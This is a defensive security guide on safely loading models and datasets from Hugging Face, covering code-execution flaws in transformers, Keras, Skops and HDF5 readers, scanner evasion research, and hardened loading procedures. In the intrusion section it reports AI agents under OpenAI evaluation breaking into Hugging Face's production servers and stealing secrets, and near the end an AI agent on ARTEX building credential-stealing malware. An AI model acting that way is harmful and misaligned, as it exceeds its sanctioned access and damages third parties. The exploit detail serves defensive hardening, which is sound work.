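### Code execution with the flag off

CVE-2026-4372 let a model run code in transformers even with `trust_remote_code` off and its weights in safetensors. Pluto Security, which found the vulnerability, traces it in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* to three design choices that were harmless separately.

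1. When transformers reads a model's `config.json`, it copies each setting onto a configuration object. It also copied settings with names that begin with an underscore, which Python programmers use for internal values that outsiders should not change.
2. One internal setting selects the code that computes attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to each other. Transformers discarded the public version of this setting when it read a configuration, but it did not discard the internal one.
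3. If the value had the form of a repository name, with an account, a slash and a name, transformers treated it as a kernel, a package of fast code for graphics processors. It downloaded the package from the hub and imported it, which ran the package's Python.

An attacker therefore needed two repositories, one with an ordinary-looking model and another with the code. The victim saw no warning. A production machine that could reach only an internal mirror would have been safe, because it could not have fetched the kernel.

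The flaw affected transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, from August 2025 until Hugging Face released 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. Attackers could exploit it only on machines that had the optional `kernels` package. Some people install this package deliberately, and others get it by installing transformers with all its extras.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions during those 27 weeks, using public statistics from PyPI, the Python package site. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), a press report, gives the same figure and attributes it to the researchers. This is a count of downloads, not machines, and automated builds can download the same package many times a day. It also includes downloads by people who did not have `kernels`, a package that Pluto Security found had about 1.7 million downloads in the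 same period, less than 1 per cent of the larger figure.

Pluto Security argues that the `kernels` requirement concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because the servers with graphics processors are the ones that hold valuable credentials. That point is fair, but the number of exposed machines must have been much closer to the smaller figure than to the larger one. Pluto Security's evidence is a working demonstration, and the real attack it cites for comparison, the privacy-filter imitation, relied on people running a script by hand.

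Nearly three months after the fix, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads. Updating transformers does not fix flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. Three such flaws became public in August 2026, so teams that use diffusers need to follow its advisories and update it separately.

### Metadata that chooses a function

Unit 42 found a similar problem in three research libraries whose models are on Hugging Face. All three use Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta. Its `instantiate` function creates a Python object from a class name and settings written in a configuration file. The function accepts the name of anything Python can call, including functions that run arbitrary code, but the libraries' developers appear to have assumed that it would accept only classes.

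NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for speech and language models, stores each model in an archive that contains a configuration file. NeMo passed that configuration to Hydra without checking it, and had probably done so since 2020. In January 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 700 models in this format.

Uni2TS, a Salesforce library for forecasting, works only with safetensors. Its users were still at risk because the library read part of the model's design from a separate `config.json` and passed it to Hydra.

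FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, could also read its configuration from the metadata section of a safetensors file. It converted the text there into Python values and passed them to Hydra, which used them to call a function. An attacker could therefore put the harmful instruction in a valid safetensors file without exploiting any flaw in the format.

Unit 42 reported the flaws in April 2025, and all three developers fixed them that year. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used them. The same weakness may well exist elsewhere. In October 2025 Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way.

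### Settings with "safe" in the name

Digregorio and colleagues examined the source code of Keras and Skops, both of which are advertised as able to load a complete model securely. Keras is a deep-learning library closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, and Hugging Face introduced Skops as a safer way to share scikit-learn models. Both describe a model in JSON instead of pickle. The researchers found six new flaws, each of which let a malicious model run code.

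Keras has a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, which blocks Python code embedded in a model. A model's JSON file could still name an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Keras responded by accepting only names from a short list of trusted modules, mainly its own. Researchers then used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off and then load a second model. They also found that Keras ignored the setting without warning when a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format.

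Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file for the user to approve before loading. The check used some fields of the file while the loading code used others, so a user could approve a harmless name and run something else. Another Skops function, which prepares a model's description page, switched to pickle without warning if the file was not in the Skops format.

Google's security team told the researchers that it did not regard safe mode as a security boundary and that "models are code", but the Keras developers still fixed the HDF5 flaw.

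The names of these settings affect how comfortable people feel loading models. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people who had experience loading or sharing models the same Keras command with safe mode off and on. With safe mode on, their average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The change was large, though the group was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, whose name describes only what it loads, comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0.

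### The pattern behind these flaws

In the transformers, Hydra and Keras cases, and in the two flaws in Skops's approval check, a library used text from a stranger's file to choose which code to import or call. Hardly any of these cases required a pickle file or the remote-code flag. The text was in a configuration file, which most reviewers treat as harmless.

| Library | What the attacker's text selected | Version or date with the fix |
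|---|---|---|
| transformers (CVE-2026-4372) | A kernel package to download and import | 5.3.0 |
| NeMo (CVE-2025-23304) | Any function, through Hydra | 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS (CVE-2026-22584) | Any function, through Hydra | 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | Any function, through Hydra | June 2025 |
| Keras (CVE-2025-1550) | Any Python function, as a layer | 3.9 |
| Keras (CVE-2025-9906) | Keras's own functions, to switch off safe mode | Included in 3.11.3 |
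| Skops (CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413) | Functions other than those the user approved | 0.12.0 |

Hydra's fix added a list of forbidden functions, but Python can reach the same function under several names, so an attacker can choose one that is not on the list. Accepting only approved names is better, although a trusted module can itself contain dangerous functions, as Keras's did. After checking the name, NeMo's fix also checks that the object the name refers to is of an expected kind and comes from an expected module.

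A team reviewing a model should read its configuration files as well as its Python. Warning signs include names of Python modules or functions, a value that refers to another repository, and settings that begin with an underscore. The team should also record which library will load the model, since an unusual research library adds code that few people have examined.

### Choosing a format and a setting

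ONNX is the most restrictive of the common formats that can store a complete model. It describes the model as a sequence of operations from a fixed set, and the program that runs the model supplies the code for each operation. Digregorio and colleagues note that ONNX is better suited to running models than to training them, and that many scikit-learn models do not convert to it.

| Format and setting | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
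|---|---|---|
| Safetensors, remote-code flag off | Code in the weights and Python files in the repository | Libraries that misuse configuration or metadata |
| ONNX | Anything outside its set of operations | Add-on operation libraries and flaws in the program that runs the model |
| PyTorch file, `weights_only=True`, version 2.10.0 or later | Functions outside a short approved list | New flaws in the restricted interpreter; the model's code must come from elsewhere |
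| Skops 0.13.0 or later | Types that the user has not approved | Mistaken approvals and gaps in the check |
| Keras 3.11.3 or later, `safe_mode=True` | Embedded Python code and most outside functions | Misuse of functions inside Keras |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Pickle | Operations in the model that can read files or use the network |
| PyTorch file with `weights_only=False`, or any `.joblib` file | Nothing | Any code the publisher chooses |
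| Any format, remote-code flag on | Nothing in the repository's Python files | Any code the publisher chooses |

For an ordinary language model, the loading call should state every choice so that a later change in the library's defaults can't alter it:

```python
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "publisher/model",
    revision="<full 40-character hash>",
    trust_remote_code=False,
    use_safetensors=True,
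)
```

If this call fails because the model needs custom code, the team has several options. In order of preference, they are:

1. **Use a library version that includes the design.** Developers often ask for popular new designs to become part of transformers, and when that happens the flag is no longer necessary. A short wait or an upgrade may solve the problem.
2. **Use an ONNX version from the same publisher.** This works for running a model without further training. Converting it yourself means running the custom code once, so do that in an isolated environment.
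3. **Review the code and keep your own copy.** Read every Python file that the model imports, including files in other repositories. Look for pickle, for text executed as code, and for downloads without a fixed version. Then store the code with the organisation's own software and load the weights from safetensors. Somebody has to repeat the review before accepting an update.
4. **Turn on the flag for that one call, in an isolated job.** Set both `revision` and `code_revision` to full hashes. The job should have no credentials and no network access after the download. This is reasonable for an experiment, but production systems should use one of the options above.
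5. **Choose another model.** If nobody has time to read the code and the job can't run in isolation, the team has no basis for trusting the publisher with its machines.

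## Loading datasets without running the publisher's code

Although transformers users can still choose to run a publisher's Python, Hugging Face's datasets library stopped running code from dataset repositories in version 4.0.0, released in July 2025. The change removed the easiest way to attack users through a dataset. Attackers can still write data files and settings that make trusted loading code open the wrong file or follow their instructions, and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began that way.

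### Why datasets came with scripts

Researchers publish data in whatever layout suited the original project, such as a zip archive of text files with one word per line or a folder of recordings with the labels in a spreadsheet. Early versions of the datasets library could not read most of these layouts, so the publisher supplied a Python loading script. The script listed the columns and their types, downloaded the raw files, divided them into training and test sets, and produced the rows one at a time. When somebody called `load_dataset`, the library downloaded the script and ran it.

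Loading scripts suited publishers, who could leave the data on its original website and publish only the instructions for fetching it. But they made datasets harder to check, because the repository might contain no data, and pinning its revision fixed the script but not the files it downloaded. The script also ran with all the permissions of the user's program, as a model's custom code does.

The hub had the same problem. Its dataset viewer shows sample rows on a dataset's web page, so it has to open the dataset on the hub's own servers. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, someone replying on the hub's behalf explained that the team had to turn the viewer off for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it, and recommended publishing in CSV or Parquet instead.

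### From asking for consent to removing scripts

Hugging Face removed support for dataset scripts in stages. Version 2.16 of its `datasets` library, released at the end of 2023, introduced a `trust_remote_code` argument, but scripts still ran by default, with a warning. From version 2.20, in June 2024, the user had to pass the argument or agree at a prompt. Version 4.0.0 ended script support. The library now looks for a Python file with the same name as the dataset and stops with an error if it finds one, whatever arguments the user passes.

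Programs that had worked for years then failed. One user could no longer load CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with labels for people, places and organisations, which many language-processing courses use. The reply in the thread *Cannot load Conll2003* suggests either loading a copy without a script from another account or downgrading the library to version 3.6.0 or earlier.

GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, failed in the same way. NelsonGc reported the failure in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*. A maintainer replied that they had no time to convert the dataset and invited a contribution, and another user submitted a Parquet version. GAIA's questions come with attachments such as PDFs, images and spreadsheets, and the library can't decode a column of mixed file types, so the user proposed keeping a column of file paths that people could use to open the attachments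 themselves.

Downgrading is the worse of the two solutions for CoNLL-2003. Version 3.6.0 runs a script only if the `trust_remote_code` flag is set, but "or earlier" also allows versions before 2.20, which run scripts without it. The program also uses the older library for every other dataset it loads, without later security fixes. Teams can find such downgrades by searching their dependency files for a `datasets` version below 4 and their code for `trust_remote_code` in calls to `load_dataset`.

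### How the July 2026 intrusion began

Removing scripts did not protect Hugging Face's own servers; the attackers reached the production systems through one of the hub's processing workers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attackers were AI agents OpenAI was evaluating at the time.

The entry had four steps.

1. **Remote addresses.** The agents first tried to make the worker fetch data from the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues temporary keys. According to Elastic, a security-software company, these attempts failed because the worker checked addresses against a list of permitted ones.
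2. **Local files.** The agents then uploaded valid files in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. HDF5 has a feature called external raw storage, by which a file can declare that its numbers are in another file and give the path. The agents' files gave paths on the worker itself. The check did not stop this, because it covered remote addresses and not local paths, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out.
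3. **Files returned as data.** The worker read the local files with its own permissions and returned their contents as rows of the dataset. One was `/proc/self/environ`, a special file through which a Linux program can read its own environment variables. The agents obtained the worker's secrets and tokens, along with its source code, without running any code on it.
4. **Code execution.** Later, the agents put an instruction in a template, a text with placeholders that a program fills in. The worker evaluated it with Jinja2, a widely used Python template engine, and ran the agents' Python. They now had a foothold inside the production systems and moved from there into other internal clusters.

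The worker's source code would have helped anyone looking for the template flaw, but the published accounts do not show that the agents found it that way. It is clearer that the third step was so serious because there were secrets in the environment. Without them, the agents would have obtained only source code and whatever ordinary files the worker could read.

Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that the attacker ran code through a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July replaced the dataset loader with the HDF5 read, which ran no code. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. The timeline is better evidence than the first account because Hugging Face had by then reconstructed the agents' actions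 from the agents' own logs and compared them with the logs of its dataset workers.

An operator of a similar service who read only the first account could reasonably conclude that refusing dataset scripts was enough, and would leave the HDF5 route open.

Accounts also differ on where the local path was. noze describes a dataset configuration that pointed to local files instead of web addresses, while the HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, describes paths inside the HDF5 files. The timeline's summary supports the HDF Group's description, but it also describes the HDF5 read and the template as both going through a loader controlled by the dataset's configuration. A service should check for local paths in both the configuration and the HDF5 files.

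### Whether HDF5 was at fault

The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* disputes some later accounts that called the file read an HDF5 vulnerability. External storage has been a documented feature since HDF5 1.0.0 in 1998, and the library read the files as designed. The library has only the permissions of the program that uses it. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

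The HDF Group has an interest in making this argument, but it is right that installing a newer HDF5 cannot fix the problem. Hugging Face closed the route by changing its own dataset-processing software. Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, also accepts that "working as designed" does not settle the matter, because a feature for trusted scientific work now operates in services that accept uploads from anyone.

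HDF5 may later get a better default, as developers are discussing a single control that would cover every way a file can refer to another. Heber and Pourmal (2026), in *HDF5 Audit Report*, describe it as a proposal and note that h5py, the main Python library for HDF5, had no direct way to enforce such a rule. Until such a control exists, each application has to refuse these file references itself. For services that follow paths chosen by an uploaded file and can also read sensitive local files, the audit recommends containing the problem before the next job and within 24 hours at most.

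### Other ways an HDF5 file reaches outside itself

External storage is one of several such features. An external link makes an object in another HDF5 file appear as part of the current one, and a virtual dataset assembles its contents from pieces of other files. An HDF5 file can also require a filter plugin, which is compiled code that decompresses the data. The library looks for the plugin in certain folders and loads it. The file cannot supply the plugin, so an attacker would need another way to place one on the machine.

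Keras shows how easy it is to block some of these and miss others:

- **External storage.** A malicious weights file could make Keras read any file that the user could read and load its bytes as model weights. The GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) notes that Keras's safe mode did not help, because it checks only how the library rebuilds objects.
- **Virtual datasets.** The fix for external storage did not check for them, so a malicious model could still read other HDF5 files on the victim's machine. Rapid7, a security firm, lists this flaw as CVE-2026-12480, with fixes in versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1.
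- **External links.** Keras had functions that rejected them, but two other parts of the library did not use those functions. OSV's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026) gives versions up to 3.14.0 as vulnerable.

A team that loads Keras models therefore needs 3.14.1 or later, which is newer than the version that fixed the code-execution flaws described earlier.

The datasets library has its own HDF5 reader, so `load_dataset` can open a stranger's HDF5 file on a laptop as well as on the hub's servers. The accounts of the intrusion do not name a release of the public library that refuses external storage. It is safest to assume an installed copy may follow external-storage references, and to leave HDF5 files out of the download.

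A project that must use HDF5 should inspect each file before reading any data. In h5py, a dataset's `external` property lists outside storage and `is_virtual` identifies a virtual dataset. SecureLayer7, another security firm, advises refusing any file with external storage. A program can also list a group's links without following them and refuse any external links. Heber and Pourmal add that the check and the read must use the same open file, since an attacker might replace the file between the two.

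Two environment variables also help. Setting `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD` to `::` turns off plugin loading, and `HDF5_EXTFILE_PREFIX` sets the folder where the library looks for external storage. The second applies only to relative paths, so it would not stop an absolute path like the one used in the intrusion. Loading the data in a process that cannot read sensitive files gives stronger protection than either variable.

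### File paths in a dataset's metadata

The attackers in July could read the worker's files because the service sent the rows back to them. On a developer's own machine, a malicious dataset can load a local file into a table, but the table stays on that machine, and the attacker gains nothing unless the developer shares it.

A flaw in the datasets library could leak a developer's private files. The library's loaders for image and audio folders use a metadata file whose `file_name` column links each row to a file. The library did not check that the name stayed inside the dataset's folder, so a malicious name could point to any file the developer could read. When the developer saved the dataset or uploaded it to the hub, the library copied that file's contents into the output. Someone who cleaned up a public image collection and republished it could therefore publish a private key.

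OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and lists every version up to and including 5.0.0 as vulnerable. However, a machine-readable field in the same entry gives 5.0.0 as the fixed version, so a dependency checker relying on that field would wrongly pass 5.0.0. Teams should install a later release and confirm that it includes the fix, commit f989ef9.

Unpacking archives caused a related problem because the library writes to a predictable location. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026), someone with access to the same machine could plant a symbolic link there (a file that redirects to another location) and make the library overwrite files elsewhere. This mainly concerns shared research computers and is another reason not to share a cache folder. Commit ad2d853 contains the fix.

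The file paths that GAIA's users wanted to keep carry a similar risk, because any program that opens the attachments relies on them. Before opening a file, the program should resolve its full path, including any symbolic links, and reject it if it falls outside the dataset's folder.

### Templates

fsspec, a Python library that presents many kinds of storage as one file system, accepts a "reference" file that maps names to parts of other files. Publishers can use templates in this file to generate the addresses instead of writing out long lists. noze reports that the agents delivered their template through such a file.

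Jinja2 templates can contain expressions as well as placeholders, and an expression can reach Python's functions unless the program restricts it. Transformers uses Jinja's sandbox to evaluate chat templates, which format a conversation as the text a model expects. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* contrasts this with SGLang, a program for serving language models, which evaluated a publisher's template without a sandbox (CVE-2026-5760).

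Jinja's sandbox has also had flaws, such as CVE-2025-27516, which let a template escape it and was fixed in version 3.1.6. Datasets need templates much less than chat models do, so an ingestion job should refuse them rather than try to evaluate them safely. According to trackr.live, neither of the routes into Hugging Face has a CVE number, so a vulnerability scanner will not find the same mistake in another company's loader.

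### Pickled fields, and flaws in the Arrow and Parquet readers

Data files can also contain pickle. NumPy, the standard array library for Python, uses it to store arrays of arbitrary Python objects. Since version 1.16.3, `np.load` does not load such arrays unless the caller passes `allow_pickle=True`. pandas can use pickle to store object columns in HDF5 files, and `read_hdf` unpickles them when it loads the file. A Parquet or CSV column can hold pickled bytes as binary data or text. The bytes run no code until a program unpickles them, perhaps because the dataset's description includes code for doing so.

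Parquet has no instruction for running code, but flaws in the software that reads it have let files do so. Most Python programs read Parquet with PyArrow, which also handles Arrow, the format of the datasets library's cache. PyArrow let programmers define new column types and saved the definitions as pickle in the file's metadata. In versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0, opening an untrusted Parquet, Arrow or Feather file (Feather is based on Arrow) could therefore run code (CVE-2023-47248). The Arrow package for R, a statistics language, had a similar flaw (CVE-2024-52338).

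Java programs had a different vulnerability, in the parquet-avro module. The module read a description of the columns from the file's metadata, and that description could name a Java class for the module to instantiate (CVE-2025-30065). As in the Hydra and Keras cases, text in an untrusted file determined which code ran. Version 1.15.1 limited the classes to certain trusted packages, but the default list was too broad, so the developers corrected it in 1.15.2 (CVE-2025-46762).

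These flaws are a reason to keep Parquet readers up to date rather than avoid the format, because users could install a fix for each one.

| What the dataset contains | What the attacker gains | Setting or version that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A loading script | Code execution | datasets 4.0.0 or later |
| A `file_name` that leads out of the folder | Local files, if the victim shares the result | A datasets release after 5.0.0 that includes commit f989ef9 |
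| An archive, on a machine the attacker can also use | Overwritten files | Commit ad2d853; a private cache folder |
| A template | Code execution | Refuse templates; Jinja 3.1.6 or later, with its sandbox, where a program must use them |
| HDF5 external storage, external links or virtual datasets | Local files | Refuse the file; for Keras models, 3.14.1 or later |
| An HDF5 file that needs a plugin | Code already planted on the machine | `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD` set to `::` |
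| Pickled NumPy or pandas objects | Code execution | `allow_pickle=False`; avoid `read_pickle` and `read_hdf` |
| Arrow, Feather or Parquet, read in Python | Code execution | PyArrow 14.0.1 or later |
| Parquet, read with Java's parquet-avro | Code execution | 1.15.2 or later |
| Arrow or Parquet, read in R | Code execution | arrow 17.0.0 or later |

The versions in the table are minimums for these particular flaws. The current release of each reader is usually the better choice.

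### A procedure for taking in a dataset

The procedure below assumes that the team has already confirmed the publisher and recorded the full commit hash.

1. **Take Parquet or plain text.** CSV and JSON are also acceptable, although a spreadsheet program may run formulas that somebody has put in a CSV file. Download only the data files, by name pattern, so that scripts, HDF5 files and pickles never arrive.
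2. **Use the reader directly.** Load the downloaded files with the library's built-in Parquet, CSV or JSON reader. If the program passes the repository's name to `load_dataset`, the publisher's configuration decides which files the library opens and how.
3. **Refuse paths and templates.** If the team does need the publisher's configuration, it should reject absolute paths, paths that lead to a parent folder, web addresses, fsspec reference files and template markers.
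4. **Declare the schema.** List the expected columns and their types in the loading code. A text dataset has no need of a binary column, and nobody should unpickle one to see what it contains.
5. **Set limits.** A small file can expand enormously or declare a huge table. Keras had such a flaw, according to Heber and Pourmal, because it reserved memory for whatever size an HDF5 file declared (CVE-2026-0897). The ingestion job should run with fixed limits on memory, disk space and time.
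6. **Convert everything else in isolation.** If the data exists only as HDF5, pickle or a loading script, open it once in a disposable job that has no credentials. Take only Parquet out of the job, and put it through the same checks as a download.
7. **Store the result.** Copy the Parquet files to the internal mirror with their checksums and the hash of the source revision. Training jobs then load from the mirror and never open the original.

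A team that accepts datasets from customers needs the same procedure. If the job returns rows or error messages to the person who uploaded the file, it should also have access only to that dataset, because anything the job can read may reach that person.

### CoNLL-2003 from start to finish

Suppose an old training program calls `load_dataset("conll2003")` and fails after an upgrade. An engineer finds the forum thread and asks to go back to version 3.6.0. The reviewer refuses and looks at the thread's other suggestion, the copy of the dataset at lhoestq/conll2003.

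The account does not belong to the dataset's original publisher, so the reviewer first checks who owns it. The same user name appears on GitHub as the author of the change that removed scripts from the datasets library. This is good evidence that the account belongs to a maintainer, but not proof, because different people can use the same name on two websites. The reviewer looks for a link between the accounts, reads the file list and records the full commit hash.

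The next step is to download only the Parquet files, without sending a hub token, and load them with the built-in reader and a declared schema:

```python
from datasets import Features, List, Value, load_dataset
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

snapshot_download(
    "lhoestq/conll2003",
    repo_type="dataset",
    revision="<full 40-character hash>",
    allow_patterns=["*.parquet"],
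    local_dir="conll2003",
    token=False,
)

columns = Features({
    "id": Value("string"),
    "tokens": List(Value("string")),
    "pos_tags": List(Value("int64")),
    "chunk_tags": List(Value("int64")),
    "ner_tags": List(Value("int64")),
})

train = load_dataset(
    "parquet",
    data_files="conll2003/**/train-*.parquet",
    features=columns,
    split="train",
)
```

The three tag columns hold numbers that stand for grammatical and name labels. If a file contains an extra column, or values the library can't convert to the declared type, the load stops with an error. The reviewer repeats the call for the validation and test files and compares the row counts with the dataset's usual 14,041 sentences for training, 3,250 for validation and 3,453 for testing.

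Labels may have been altered even if the counts match. That risk is acceptable for a classroom exercise, but if the model will go into a product, the reviewer should build a second copy from the original source. CoNLL-2003 is plain text, with one word and its labels on each line, and a 2026 release of the datasets library added a built-in reader for this layout, so a reviewer who can get the original text files doesn't need the script.

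If the script is the only way to get the data, the reviewer reads it first. The script then runs once in a disposable container with datasets 3.6.0, the script's revision fixed by hash and `trust_remote_code=True` set for that call only. The container holds no tokens or cloud keys and can reach only the hub and the website from which the script fetches its data. The job writes Parquet files, and the container is then deleted.

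The reviewer compares the two copies row by row rather than by checksum, because two programs can write identical rows to Parquet files that differ byte for byte. If the rows match, the approved Parquet files go to the mirror, and the training program loads them from there with the current version of the library.

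## Scanning downloaded files for malicious code

Scanning is one step in approving a model or dataset. It takes little effort, but it is easy to trust a clean result too much. Researchers who tried to get malicious files past scanners usually succeeded, and some malicious repositories contain nothing that a model scanner reads.

### What a scanner inspects

Most model scanners are static, meaning they examine a file without loading it. A pickle file names the functions that Python calls to rebuild its contents. A static scanner translates the file's instructions into readable form, finds those functions and checks them against a list that its developers maintain. Antivirus programs also examine files without loading them, but they look for signatures of known malware in files of any format.

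A dynamic scanner loads the model and records what happens. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) gives the example of ModelTracer, which logs requests to the operating system, such as a request to start another program. Disguised instructions still produce these requests, so they are harder to hide from a dynamic scanner. However, the scanner has to run the untrusted file, which takes more computing power and a well-isolated machine. It can also miss anything the file doesn't do during the test.

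### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

A scanner with a denylist flags a file that uses a function known to be dangerous. Few Python functions run arbitrary code directly, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains that listing only those is not enough. Many ordinary functions in Python and its libraries call them, so a file can name a function that is not on the list and still run an attacker's code.

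An allowlist permits only functions known to be safe, so a function nobody has thought about fails the check. But each machine-learning library needs different functions, and these change between releases, so a general-purpose scanner that used an allowlist would flag many harmless models.

Hugging Face's own pickle scanner, picklescan, uses both an allowlist and a denylist. If a function is on neither, the hub warns the user and leaves the decision to them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that finds names in English text, which was made with the flair library and has been downloaded over a million times. The hub warned that some of the model's imports were suspicious. PyTorch's weights-only loader, which has its own allowlist, could not load the model, so flair turns that protection off. The researchers established that the model was harmless by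 reading its instructions and then flair's source code, which few users have the time or expertise to do.

### What the hubs scan

Hugging Face runs several scanners, which look for different things.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware in any file | Models and datasets |
| VirusTotal | Matches in a large database of malware reports | Models and datasets |
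| picklescan | Functions that a pickle file imports | Models |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Code hidden in pickle, Keras and other formats | Models |
| JFrog's scanner | Code that runs on loading, and whether it is malicious | Models |

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans files for malware at each commit or when somebody visits the repository's page. A file with no badge may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file passed. VirusTotal added its results to the hub's file pages in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, report that this covers over 2.2 million public repositories.

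Antivirus programs detect pickle attacks poorly. Pradhan and colleagues compared scanners on four sample models, three of which used attacks that other researchers had already published. ClamAV missed all four. VirusTotal caught one, which only one of its 77 antivirus engines recognised. Hugging Face's picklescan caught the three older attacks and missed the new one.

Datasets get less specialised scrutiny than models. Attackers got into Hugging Face in July 2026 using valid HDF5 files that contained paths to other files. Because a path is neither malware nor code, a clean scan is weak evidence that a dataset has no file references or templates that a loader could mishandle. Scanned files may also remain available elsewhere. HiddenLayer reports that Hugging Face sent every file from the July attackers' repositories to VirusTotal, where subscribers can still read them. If a team publishes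 a confidential file by mistake, deleting the repository may not remove every copy.

Users of other hubs have much less to rely on. Pradhan and colleagues write that OpenCSG uses Gentel, a closed-source scanner. Siddiq and colleagues had found no documented scanning there, so OpenCSG may have added Gentel since or used it without documenting it.

### How often altered files get past scanners

Liu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in two places, the code that opens a model file and the functions that the file can call. They used automated analysis to trace how five libraries (NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo) go from a loading command to pickle, then checked the results by hand. To find functions, they combined a program that traces data through source code with a language model that judged whether each candidate was usable. They tested the resulting files on four scanners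 and found three classes of weakness:

- **Files the scanner doesn't fully open.** Libraries accept archives, compressed files and old formats that a scanner may not unpack. Of 22 ways of reaching pickle, all the scanners missed 19.
- **Scans that stop with an error.** The researchers found nine ways to make a scanner fail on a malformed file, and seven of them worked against every scanner.
- **Functions missing from the list.** They found 133 functions that could run an attacker's code indirectly. Even the best scanner missed 89 per cent of them.

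The second weakness is the easiest for users to deal with, because they can reject any file whose scan fails. The 89 per cent figure comes from files that experts built to evade scanners, so it does not estimate the share of malicious files already on a hub that a scanner would miss. The researchers reported their findings, and NVIDIA, Keras, Protect AI and the picklescan developers acknowledged them. When Pradhan and colleagues later tested one of the published sample models, six of eight scanners caught it.

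Pradhan and colleagues attacked the allowlist. A scanner checks a function's name but not whether the code behind that name on the user's machine is the original, so a permitted name does not guarantee safe behaviour if an attacker can replace that code. The researchers built three attacks and a benchmark, PickleBench, which inserts the attacks into harmless models, and tested ten scanners and four hubs. Their strongest attack evaded the scanners 63 per cent of the time on average.

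They also report that this attack is the first to get past PyTorch's weights-only loader. An attacker must deliver the replacement code as well as the pickle, so protecting the software on the machine still helps. However, weights-only loading gives a weaker guarantee than safetensors. The researchers' proposed changes raised the loader's F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, by 19 per cent.

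### An allowlist for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make allowlists practical by generating a separate one for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which types of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. During loading, it replaces Python's pickle module and blocks anything not on the allowlist. For the flair model, it identified the expected functions and loaded the file without manual review.

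The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some constructed. It loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless models, rejected all the malicious ones and added about 2.6 per cent to running time. PyTorch's weights-only loader opened 22 per cent fewer of the harmless models. About 51 harmless models failed to load with PickleBall, so a team that adopted it would need another option for those.

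PickleBall blocks calls to arbitrary functions, but an attacker may still find a harmful use for the functions that a library needs, and Kellas and colleagues expect attackers to try this. The user must also know which library made the model and trust its source code. The weakness that ShadowPickle exploits could affect any list of names, including one for a single library.

The same paper reports that 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model in March 2025, and estimates that 21 per cent of models existed only in that format. Allowing only safetensors would therefore exclude a noticeable minority of popular models, although that share may have fallen since. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories tested, 15.4 per cent had a model that the weights-only loader would refuse.

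### Repositories with nothing for a model scanner to read

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned whose files contained credential-stealing code instead of model weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by JFrog, which has high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool in which a language model plans and carries out attacks on a target. ARTEX was made for legitimate security testing, but Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that the FBI had warned of its use in real intrusions eleven days earlier. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

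The first model's code could run through Python files if the user set the remote-code flag, through two pickle files, or through a chat template. The code collected environment variables and server credentials, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after publication, the code ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's API key and database password.

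The account then published nine malformed repositories that tested a tokenizer loader. Five hours after the first model, and under a new name, it published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. Its malicious code was in Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no real victims, and both repositories for stolen data were empty.

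Users who kept the remote-code flag off and used the current defaults of PyTorch and transformers were protected from both models without any scan.

Attackers can also host the malware outside the hub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Spaces that sent visitors to GitHub and then to a fake download page with instructions to paste a command into Windows. A scan of the files on the hub would not have examined the program the command installed.

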